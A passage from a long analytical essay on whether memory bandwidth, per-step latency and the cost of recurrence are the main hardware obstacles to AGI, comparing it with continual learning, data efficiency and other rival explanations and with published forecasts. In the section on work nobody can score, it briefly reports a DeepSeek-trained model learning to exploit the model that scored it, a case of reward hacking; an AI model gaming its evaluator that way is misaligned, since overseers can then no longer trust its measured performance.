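|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 27 TB/s | 19 ms |
| 72 GB200s | 576 TB/s | 0.87 ms |
| 72 Rubins | 1,382 TB/s | 0.36 ms |

Cannell's remark about copies was therefore too pessimistic for chips with fast enough links. But most of the improvement came from a single jump in group size, which the Rubin rack does not repeat. NVIDIA had planned to call that rack NVL144, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results* points out that it holds as many GPU packages as its predecessor and that NVIDIA had only changed how it counted GPUs.

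### Whether memory is catching up with arithmetic

The number of copies needed to keep a chip busy, ignoring the caches, is a fair way to compare chips that use different number formats.

| Chip | Number format | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 295 |
| GB200 | 4-bit | 313 |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 469 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 208 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 456 |

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has narrowed for 16-bit numbers but widened for the shorter formats that companies increasingly use. Between the GB200 and the GB300, NVIDIA raised the speed of 4-bit arithmetic by half and left memory bandwidth unchanged.

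The trend looks somewhat better for the world's chips taken together. Epoch AI finds that their total memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year and their total arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold, so bandwidth per unit of arithmetic rises by about 20% a year. According to Epoch AI, the chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million TB per second. That equals the memory traffic of 7,000 to 700,000 brains, by Cannell's estimate.

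Capacity for running agents has grown faster still. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold estimate uses an index that rates chips on their memory and links as well as their FLOP. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian report on the finding, adds that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, supply almost three quarters of this capacity. All of these figures measure total output, though, and generating 4.6 times as many tokens in total does not necessarily mean generating any one text faster.

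### The delay that bandwidth does not remove

Epoch AI fitted its model to real test runs and found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step. The chips reached 30% of their advertised bandwidth in those runs, and at that rate a rack of GB200s needs 2.9 milliseconds to read Kimi K2.6's weights. With the delay added, a copy running alone would generate about 127 tokens per second without speculative decoding, compared with 1,150 if the advertised bandwidth were the only limit.

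A Rubin rack with the same delay and efficiency would take 6.2 milliseconds per token. It has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the older rack, but the copy would run only 27% faster.

| Change to the Rubin rack | Time per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 ms | 161 |
| Ten times the bandwidth | 5.1 ms | 195 |
| A tenth of the delay | 1.7 ms | 586 |
| Both | 0.62 ms | 1,610 |

Published tests fall in the same range. In November 2026, the benchmarking group MLCommons released results for the Rubin rack, and Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) uses them to show how much speed depends on load. Each user received 160.9 tokens per second when the rack handled five requests at once, but 31.9 when it handled 1,536, and at that higher load one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. The 160.9 figure probably matches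 the calculated 161 by luck, since the test ran five requests at once and may have used a different model.

In the same results, total output fell from 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 requests to 804 with five, while each user's text arrived five times faster. If both tests used the same number of chips, each token took about 61 times as much chip time in the faster test.

Chip makers' headline figures obscure this tradeoff. NVIDIA advertises up to 35 times lower cost per token for the GB300 than for Hopper, the H100's generation. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), an NVIDIA post, claims a further 35-fold advantage for Rubin over the GB300. Together, these figures imply that tokens became about 1,200 times cheaper while each chip's bandwidth grew less than sixfold. The comparisons probably use speeds that the older systems could barely reach, and at which they could serve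 very few users. Better software also accounts for some of the difference.

### Chips with the weights on board

Another way to raise bandwidth is to keep the model in memory on the processor chip. GPUs store most of their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. Static random-access memory (SRAM) sits among the processor's arithmetic units and is much faster, but each bit takes up far more space.

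Cerebras builds its chips around SRAM. It makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, which factories normally cut into dozens of chips. According to Stratechery, the Cerebras WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM and can read from it at 21,000 TB per second. That is about half the H100's memory and more than 6,000 times its bandwidth.

The comparison is too favourable to Cerebras because a wafer is much larger than an H100. The largest square that fits on a 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 52 chips of the maximum printable size. Per chip-sized area, the WSE-3 has about 120 times the H100's bandwidth and about a hundredth of its memory.

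Kimi K2.6's weights would fill 12 wafers. Reading them one wafer after another would take 24 microseconds, so memory speed alone would in theory allow 42,000 tokens per second. In practice, sending results between wafers and working through the layers would take much longer than reading the weights.

The KV caches are a bigger problem. For a text of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 4.5 GB, so one extra wafer can hold the caches of nine users. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB of memory, enough for the weights and the caches of almost 4,500 users. If an AI had to keep 100 million tokens of work experience in its cache, as Patel imagined, a single copy would need 80 wafers for the cache alone.

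NVIDIA now sells Groq's chips, which also rely on SRAM, alongside its GPUs. Peake reports in *AI Chip Architectures* that NVIDIA absorbed Groq's design in a $20 billion deal, and that Cerebras runs models for OpenAI. Cannell was sceptical of such chips in 2023. He said that start-ups promising to solve the memory problem with more SRAM had fooled investors, and that NVIDIA understood why this did not work, at least not yet.

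Software may reduce the need for specialized chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* compares chips from Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova with TileRT, a program meant to achieve very short delays on ordinary GPUs. If the 5-millisecond delay comes largely from software and coordination, such programs could remove much of it without new hardware.

Stratechery doubts that very fast generation will matter much in the long run. People dislike waiting for answers, but no one waits for an agent working overnight, so cheap, plentiful memory would be more useful than speed. That may be right for most commercial work, but it is less convincing for learning from long tasks, where an 88-hour attempt delays the next weight update whether or not anyone is waiting.

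### Physical limits

Cannell attributes the memory wall to geometry. The arithmetic units on a flat chip fill its area, while connections to memory beside the chip have to cross its edge. A chip twice as wide has room for four times as many units but only twice as much edge, so each unit gets half as much data. Shrinking the units makes the imbalance worse because more fit behind the same edge. Placing memory above or below the processor avoids the edge, but heat then has to escape through more layers.

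Moving data also takes energy. Each time a wire switches between 0 and 1, the energy it uses is roughly proportional to

$$C V^2$$

where $V$ is the voltage and $C$ is the wire's capacitance, which grows with its length. A bit that travels ten times as far therefore costs about ten times as much energy. This favours on-chip memory, and it means that a higher bandwidth leaves less of a chip's power for arithmetic unless engineers shorten the wires or lower the voltage. Epoch AI found that energy efficiency for arithmetic doubled every three years between 2010 and 2023, more slowly than speed did.

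Signal travel time is not yet a serious limit. A signal in a cable covers about 20 centimetres in a nanosecond, so crossing a two-metre rack takes 10 nanoseconds. In a model with 100 layers whose chips exchange results twice per layer, signal travel would take about 2 microseconds per token. The delay Epoch AI measured is 2,500 times longer, so better networks and software could still shorten it a great deal.

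The supply of memory is a more immediate constraint. AI chips used more than 90% of all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, and prices rose sharply in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. AI companies can no longer get much more by outbidding other buyers, so the industry has to make more. This quickly uses up factory capacity. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) estimates that HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, the ordinary memory in computers.

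Memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Digital Today reports that memory made up 63% of component costs by the end of 2025, with a likely range of 54% to 73%. Epoch AI expects factories for the most advanced processors to become a tighter bottleneck over the next few years.

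### Computing inside the memory

A more radical solution is to do the arithmetic where the weights are. One proposed component is the memristor, whose electrical resistance can be set and then stays put. A grid of memristors stores a layer's weights as conductances $G_{ij}$, which measure how easily current flows. The inputs arrive as voltages $V_i$, and the current in each output wire is

$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

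An analog grid of wires can store a layer's weights as conductances. When voltages are applied, each current equals a voltage times a conductance, by Ohm's law, and the currents add up where the wires meet. The grid thus performs the layer's main calculation in one step without fetching any weights. Its precision is limited because conductances drift and currents are noisy, and converting between currents and digital numbers takes time and energy.

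Neuromorphic chips go further and imitate other features of neurons, such as staying silent most of the time. Such chips would address both hardware limits, because they would not need hundreds of copies to share each reading of the weights and could run a recurrent loop without repeatedly moving the model through a narrow connection.

In 2022 Cannell predicted that early AGI would run on GPUs and that later AGI would move to neuromorphic hardware, once ordinary chips stopped becoming more energy-efficient. In 2023 he wrote that he had been excited about the technology since about 2010 and that it still seemed a decade away. Another participant in that discussion expected the industry to take a decade to settle on a technology and possibly another to produce it in quantity, which would put large-scale production in the 2040s.

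Nothing since has made an early arrival look likely. Peake lists neuromorphic, analog and photonic (light-based) chips among the designs in serious development, but not among those in real use. A reader commenting on Tim Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) complained that the essay ignored memristors, which "promise to be orders of magnitude more efficient". That promised efficiency is a reason to fund research, but it is a poor basis for a forecast until a company runs a large language model on memristors.

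### How many years each limit has left

The two growth rates for a single chip's bandwidth give a slow and a fast projection. The slow one continues the 18% a year of 2010–2023, and the fast one continues the 55% a year between the H100 and Rubin. Both assume that the fixed delay shrinks as quickly as bandwidth grows and that a chip's price stays the same. The number of years needed for a speed-up of $S$ at an annual growth factor of $g$ is

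$$\frac{\ln S}{\ln g}$$

Reaching ten times faster text generation at the same cost would take 14 years at the slow rate, until about 2040, or 5 years at the fast rate, until about 2032.

The recurrent training run needs a larger improvement. With forward steps of 1 millisecond and batches of 4 million tokens, it would take 5.8 years. To finish in 100 days, each step would have to be 21 times shorter, or 47 microseconds. In a 100-layer model, that leaves less than half a microsecond per layer.

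Even 1 millisecond is optimistic, because it excludes the fixed delay and depends on nearly perfect use of the memory. At the 6.2 milliseconds calculated for a Rubin rack, the run would take 36 years.

| Goal | Speed-up needed | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation ten times faster at equal cost | 10 | 14 years | 5 years |
| Recurrent run in 100 days, from 1 ms steps | 21 | 18 years | 7 years |
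| The same run, from 6.2 ms steps | 132 | 29 years | 11 years |
| From 6.2 ms steps, with batches of 64 million tokens | 8.3 | 13 years | 5 years |
| Only the last 1% of the run, from 6.2 ms steps | 1.3 | 20 months | 8 months |

A Cerebras-style machine could read Kimi K2.6's 4-bit weights in 24 microseconds, but training would need much more memory. Training usually uses 8 or 16 bits per weight, and the backward pass needs intermediate results from all 8,192 steps, which would take up far more space than the weights. Stratechery also considers Cerebras's links between chips a poor fit for training.

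Constant prices are also a generous assumption. Expensive memory raises the cost of chips, and Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply. Providers that can't meet demand have little reason to leave chips partly idle to speed up one user's text.

### Gains from software and algorithms

Software can improve speed without new chips. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* reports that NVIDIA raised the GB300's output on one DeepSeek-R1 test by up to 2.7 times in six months on the same machines. In November 2026, doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* said that, with more than a hundred sessions running on B200 chips, its system served DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to each user twice as fast as the widely used program vLLM.

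A doubling of this kind would cut the wait for tenfold faster generation from 14 years to 10 at the slow rate, or from 5 to less than 4 at the fast rate. Such doublings cannot continue indefinitely. If software now uses 30% of a chip's bandwidth, perfect software would read the weights only 3.3 times faster, although it could also shorten the fixed delay.

Models have much more room to improve than hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, the price falls tenfold in little more than a year, while a tenfold increase in bandwidth takes at least five. Much of the saving comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones, and smaller models also have fewer weights to read for each token.

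Developers tend to spend these savings on larger models and longer reasoning, so the newest models don't speed up at the same rate. The hardware projections apply to a model of fixed size. If AGI needs fewer weights than Kimi K2.6, generation could become ten times faster well before 2032.

Using a recurrent loop in only one layer, or only near the end of training, also saves more time than a decade of growth in bandwidth. Premise 6 is too optimistic about hardware alone, but changes like these to models and training can help solve the problem too.

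### Forecasts for recurrence and computing power

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional company adds recurrence to its leading model in March 2027. The model passes internal vectors back to its early layers, so it no longer has to express every thought in tokens. According to the scenario, companies had avoided this because it made training less efficient. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the trade-off to shift in favor of recurrence as techniques improve and reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training.

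That explanation holds up fairly well. During reinforcement learning, a model has to write its attempts token by token anyway, so recurrence adds no waiting at that stage. Suppose writing these attempts takes 80 hours of a 100-hour run. If the software saves the internal states, a recurrent model needs only a backward pass through each attempt, which takes about twice as long per step as writing it. This adds 160 hours, making the whole run about 2.6 times as long. A company might accept that for a large enough benefit, but it could not accept the years that a full run on ordinary text would take.

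If GPT-6 Astra uses looping, as The Information reported, part of the forecast came true about six months early. But looping keeps training parallel, so it avoids the inefficiency that *AI 2027* described. Recurrence over tokens could plausibly arrive in the final stages of training in 2027 or 2028. The projections put its use throughout a full training run in the 2030s at the earliest, unless larger batches work well or researchers find a way to compute the recurrence in parallel.

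Vladimir Nesov argued in 2025 that, without AGI, growth in computing power would slow once companies reached a financial limit between 2027 and 2029, when a single training system would cost about $200 billion. Growth would then fall to the rate at which chips improve in FLOP per dollar or per watt. Epoch AI found that FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.1 years up to 2023. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes seven years, compared with about 17 months at the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute.

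Spending is rising towards Nesov's limit on schedule. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued, the annual rate would pass $200 billion in late 2027, though the money would pay for many systems and for serving customers as well as training. Epoch AI adds that the leading companies have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of its chips, which they can't keep doing once they have most of them.

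Growth in supply has already slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. They found hints of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations.

A slowdown would affect the two limits less than it might seem. Bond's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), citing Epoch AI, attributes the 2.5-fold annual growth in the performance of leading AI supercomputers to a 1.6-fold increase in the number of chips and a 1.6-fold increase in performance per chip. A shortage of money would mainly slow the growth in the number of chips, and adding chips does little to speed up a single copy of a model. It would also reduce the number of copies that can practise at once, and laboratories have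 so far relied on running many copies to make up for slow generation.

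## Whether something else is the main blocker

Premise 5 calls the two hardware limits the main obstacle to AGI. AGI probably needs several things at once, so a useful definition of the main obstacle is the limit whose removal alone would bring AGI soonest. Suppose AGI needs $n$ ingredients, and at the current pace ingredient $i$ will be ready in year $t_i$. AGI then arrives in year

$$T = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

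Suppose AGI needs both suitable chips, which would be ready in 2032, and a suitable learning method, which would be ready in 2035. Having perfect chips today would not bring AGI any sooner, but having the learning method today would bring it three years sooner, so the learning method would be the main blocker. This example is too strict, because a better algorithm can partly make up for a worse chip. Even so, premise 5 needs evidence that faster generation and efficient recurrence would bring AGI sooner than any other single improvement would, not just evidence that the hardware limits are real and substantial.

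### Cannell's programmers

In his 2024 comment, Cannell used the argument to explain why companies were not replacing programmers in large numbers. GPT-4 Turbo could take in only about as many tokens as a person thinks in half a working day, and rereading them at every step was expensive. Cannell concluded that, because of the way transformers use memory, models were cheaper than people for work that needs little job-specific knowledge and much more expensive for work that needs a lot.

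Software agents have improved a great deal since then. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the programming tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that this length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically. At the 2025 rate, it would grow 12-fold in 16 months. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

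They do this on GPUs that still keep most of their memory separate from their arithmetic units. Smaller caches and cheaper stored prompts helped, so Cannell was right that memory costs mattered. But engineers reduced those costs within two years, mostly by changing models and software, and reinforcement learning made the models better at the work.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 fit Cannell's distinction better. Almost everything a mathematician needs to know about the Navier–Stokes equations is in books and papers, which transformers learn from efficiently, so a model doesn't need six months in a particular office to work on them. The proofs do count against the stronger idea that slow generation or missing recurrence prevents original thought.

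Current models are still weak at work that depends on private experience. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything except some well-defined tasks in areas such as coding and mathematics. The journalist Derek Thompson similarly quotes François Chollet as saying that AI cannot yet do the whole of any job that existed in 2022, even translation or customer support.

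Some of these failures are mundane. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to step in once, and at one point the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials. A human programmer might forget that too, but one who did the job every week would soon remember where they were.

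### Learning that lasts

Companies freeze a model's weights before they release it. The model can learn from the text in front of it, but it loses what it has learned when the session ends. In 2025 Patel described writing essays with a model. Its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs but became good after he rewrote those paragraphs himself. In the next session, what it had learned about his preferences was gone. Software can save a summary of the session, but Patel doubted that a summary could hold this kind of knowledge, any more than written notes can teach someone to play the saxophone.

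Continual learning, meaning lasting learning from experience after deployment, is the rival explanation with the widest support. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), even Kokotajlo, who expects AGI soon and dismisses most of the supposed limits of current AI, finds continual learning and data efficiency "especially plausible" as limits. He adds that models might reach human level at both within a few years.

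Cannell could answer that continual learning is itself a hardware problem. If a model keeps its experience in its KV cache, a month of work could take up terabytes. If it keeps the experience in its weights, each user needs a separate version of the model, and batching stops working because one reading of the weights no longer serves many users. A GB300 rack can serve almost 4,500 users of Kimi K2.6 with long texts when they share the same weights, but it could hold only 41 full sets of personal weights.

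Engineers can get around this by leaving the main weights alone and storing a small set of changes for each user. If the changes took 1% as much memory as the weights, each user would need 5 GB, about as much as the cache for a long text. The same rack could then serve about 2,100 users. A company could also use everyone's experience to update a single shared model overnight, although customers might object to sharing what the model learned from them.

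Nor does the learning itself need much computation. Suppose an employee's month of experience amounts to 100 million tokens, as Patel suggested, and the model uses 37 billion weights for each token. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so one pass over the month's experience takes

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{8} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That would take an H100 running at 40% of its top speed about 16 hours and cost about $31 at $2 an hour. The experience already exists by then, so the chips can process it all at once.

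But this pass would not teach the model what a person would have learned. If a client says once that she hates a typeface, a good designer remembers it and knows when it matters. One training step on the same sentence may barely change the model. Repeating the step many times might make the model avoid the typeface for every client, or damage something it had already learned. Most of the client's other remarks don't matter, and nobody has labelled the ones that do.

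Unlimited memory and bandwidth might still solve the problem another way, because a model could keep every conversation in its cache and never have to compress anything into its weights. For this to work, the model would have to notice patterns across months of events in a history of 100 million tokens, not just find a sentence when asked. Nobody has shown that a model can learn a job this way. If one could, Cannell would be largely right about continual learning. Otherwise, what's missing is a learning method, and faster chips would help mainly by making experiments cheaper.

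### Learning from less

Poor data efficiency makes continual learning harder, because a model that needs thousands of examples cannot learn much from a single employer. Patel gives the example of new video games, which people master far faster than current models do. Training a model continually with today's methods would not close that gap, because the weights would update more often but the model would learn no more from each update.

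Hardware may have contributed to this weakness without making it unavoidable. GPUs made it cheap to process trillions of tokens in parallel, and the internet supplied them, so laboratories had little reason to learn more from each token. Researchers who try can make some progress. The BabyLM challenge limits entrants to training on about as many words as a child hears. Models trained this way have reached roughly the language ability of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned from far more text. This is modest, but the teams had small budgets.

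In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo says that limits such as data inefficiency "will melt away relatively quickly" once AI has fully automated AI research. This is possible, but it is a forecast about future research and gives no particular reason to think these limits will be easy to overcome.

### An algorithm nobody has found

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever companies add to them. He believes they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has.

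His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and Byrnes thinks it starts out nearly random and learns almost everything. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome. Evolution had little time to change the design after the human and chimpanzee lineages split, yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. There are dozens of theories of what the six layers do, but no simulation based on them does anything very useful.

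Byrnes thinks a correct theory would produce an AI that could work things out for itself, as people do. Someone operating an unfamiliar robot improves within hours, without an engineer first having to develop a new kind of brain. People can also found a company and build it into a large business without outside help, which Byrnes thought AI was nowhere near doing alone.

Of the rival explanations, this one conflicts most directly with the hardware argument. Byrnes guesses that human-level AGI running at human speed would need about one gaming GPU, for training as well as for use. At $10^{14}$ FLOP per second, such a chip performs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in a year. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-6 Astra is 300,000 times higher. If Byrnes is right, the hardware for AGI has been on sale for years. Recurrence might still be part of the missing algorithm, since the cortex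 has many feedback loops, but there would be no need to wait for better chips.

Cannell drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts about evolution. In 2022 he argued that evolution had too little time to add an important new design to the human brain, so people must be cleverer than other primates because they have larger brains and longer childhoods. He thought neuroscientists would probably have found any special design in the brain already. He also thought that ideas in AI are easy to come up with but testing them takes a lot of computing, so hardware limits the speed of progress even when the advance is an algorithm. Byrnes can accept the point about evolution, because his proposed core could be something all mammals share. He disagrees about hardware, since he thinks researchers with small models could find the algorithm.

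Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could still be undiscovered, because people sometimes overlook simple things for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026, which supports his point that a solution can exist for a long time before anyone finds it. But he also expected language models to be no more than helpful tools in the search for the new algorithm, comparable to programming libraries or Google. Systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may contribute more than that.

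The main weakness of Byrnes's view is that nobody can test it until someone finds the algorithm. Each new success of language models makes the view less necessary, but none can rule it out.

### How long a new paradigm takes

Sceptics often argue that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it must be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander rejects the second step. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If $t$ years have passed since the last advance of a certain size, the chance that the next one comes within $s$ years is

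$$P = \frac{s}{s+t}$$

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote. The chance of an equally important advance is therefore 50% within nine years and $3/(3+9)$, or 25%, within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years. He thinks the growing number of researchers and help from AI could shorten the wait.

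The rule doesn't predict what the next advance will be. It might be as important as the transformer and still not provide continual learning, and AGI could need two such advances. But the argument does answer people who assume that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it won't arrive in their lifetime.

Alexander also expects little delay between the discovery and its use. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he says companies spent most of that time scaling up. Now that the computers exist, he thinks a laboratory could quickly train the new kind of model at the scale of a human brain. The hardware argument still matters here. He would be right if the new paradigm suited GPUs, but if it required a large recurrent model to train token by token, a full training run could still take years.

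### Work that nobody can score

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do on open-ended tasks. Their best evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which tested agents on the main research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

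Testing on unpublished work is a good idea because the agents could not have seen the answers. The authors could also judge the results better than most reviewers, though they knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a small sample. The test also came before GPT-6 Astra and the latest Claude models, so it shows the gap in mid-2026 but not whether the gap is growing.

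Faster chips would not provide a way to score open-ended work. A model could write a thousand research plans in an hour, but someone would still have to decide which was best. This limit is therefore largely separate from hardware, although slow generation does delay scores that come only after a long piece of work.

Patel thinks AI research has enough good measures to avoid the problem. A researcher can check how well a model predicts unseen text, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Improvements on one measure often carry over to others. Engineers designed the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that turning a vague goal into a measure that a model cannot cheat is most of the work of making AGI. The model DeepSeek trained learned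 to exploit the model that scored it, which suggests that she has a point.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They treat this as a reason to look for better ways to test drugs, not as a fixed barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) sets out the broader view and compares AI to electricity and the internet. In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

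Slow adoption by organisations could delay the benefits of AGI by decades, but it would not stop a system from counting as AGI if AGI is defined by what a system can do. It could still delay the development of those capabilities if models need experience in real jobs to become good at them.

### Physical limits on computing

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods that shrink language models, makes a broader hardware argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He objects that people who predict AGI ignore the physical reality of computation. Moving data takes time and energy, and he argues that both rise quadratically, so doubling the scale takes about four times as much. He also argues that GPUs may have little improvement left, and that making models larger will become too expensive before it produces AGI.

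Dettmers's argument also applies to training on ordinary text, so it covers far more than slow generation and missing recurrence. If he is right, hardware is the main blocker, but premise 6 is false because the limit will not go away.

The brain counts against any claim that physics rules out AGI, because it shows that general intelligence can fit into a small space and run on very little energy. This objection does not apply to the narrower claim that GPUs and transformers cannot reach AGI at an affordable cost.

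That claim looks weaker than it did when Dettmers published it in December 2025. Some Claude models have since advanced the frontier with far less training compute than the largest runs, which suggests that capability could keep rising even if training runs stopped growing. Algorithmic improvements must run out eventually, but nobody knows when. The physical limits still mean the first AGI will likely be expensive to run, unless it needs as little computation as Byrnes expects.

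### Whether anything is missing

AGI may need only more of what laboratories already do. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo describes the last ten years as a series of supposed limitations that AI overcame one after another, and he rejects the idea that deep learning has hit a wall.

The record of forecasts supports him. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Todd had predicted in 2025 that four sources of progress would keep working until 2028: training on text, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents. All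 four have kept working so far, and none requires solving either hardware limit.

Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026 to see which explained more of the improvement in text prediction. They found that data explained more. Researchers had learned to filter text better and to produce useful artificial text. This makes it less likely that model design, which includes recurrence, is what mainly holds models back. But a comparison of past designs cannot show what a very different one, such as a large model with full recurrence over tokens, would achieve.

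Patel himself has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. He reconciles the two by supposing that AI will become very good at AI research before it becomes good at most other things. It could then make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and would gain the missing abilities along the way.

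If he is right, the ingredients in $T = \max(t_1, \dots, t_n)$ are not independent. An AI that could do open-ended research would make better learning methods, data and designs, including recurrent ones, arrive sooner. AI's inability to do such research would then be the main blocker, because removing it would help to remove the others. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* shows that this was still a limit in mid-2026.

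Hardware could become more important after that, because automated researchers can rewrite software in days but would need longer to build a chip factory. For a related reason, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that automated research would lead to an explosion of progress. In a discussion with Patel and Kokotajlo, he says there is too little evidence that better AI could keep speeding up research if the supply of chips were fixed and the supply of real data roughly fixed. However, his concern is the total computation available for experiments, whereas premises 2 and 3 are about steps that have to run in order.

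### What the forecasts rest on

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because people are forecasting different things.

| Forecaster | Made in | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell | 2022 | AGI | About 75% by 2032 |
| Byrnes | 2025 | Brain-like AGI | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Hassabis | 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
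| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |

Cannell's forecast rests on compute. He ranked brains and neural networks by ability and found that the order closely followed

$$P = C \times T$$

where $C$ is the number of operations per cycle and $T$ is the number of training cycles. A honey bee's brain came to $10^{17}$ operations, a raven's to $2 \times 10^{22}$, GPT-3 to $3 \times 10^{23}$ and a human brain to $10^{25}$. By extending the growth in training compute, he predicted AI as capable as people between 2026 and 2032. He expected to need some new algorithms as well, but thought that laboratories would find them once experiments at the scale of a human brain became cheap.

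Training compute has since passed his figure for the brain many times over, so its growth can no longer explain a delay until 2032. The forecast now rests only on the expectation that cheap experiments will produce the missing algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* nevertheless describes the record of forecasts based on the brain's compute as surprisingly good. Around 2000, both Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used this approach to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

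Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has hardly changed his forecast since. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) that he called the number provisional. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis has shortened his forecast. Under Hassabis's demanding test, an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Both forecasts are personal judgements by people who see unreleased models and also have a company to promote. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. If the same correction applied to longer periods, which nobody has checked, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine.

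The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, relies on a more explicit calculation. It forecasts the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Its preferred method starts with how much AI speeds up programmers today. If $U_0$ is the speed-up now, $U_1$ is the speed-up needed and $d$ is the time in which the gain above 1 doubles, the wait is

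$$d \times \log_2 \frac{U_1 - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

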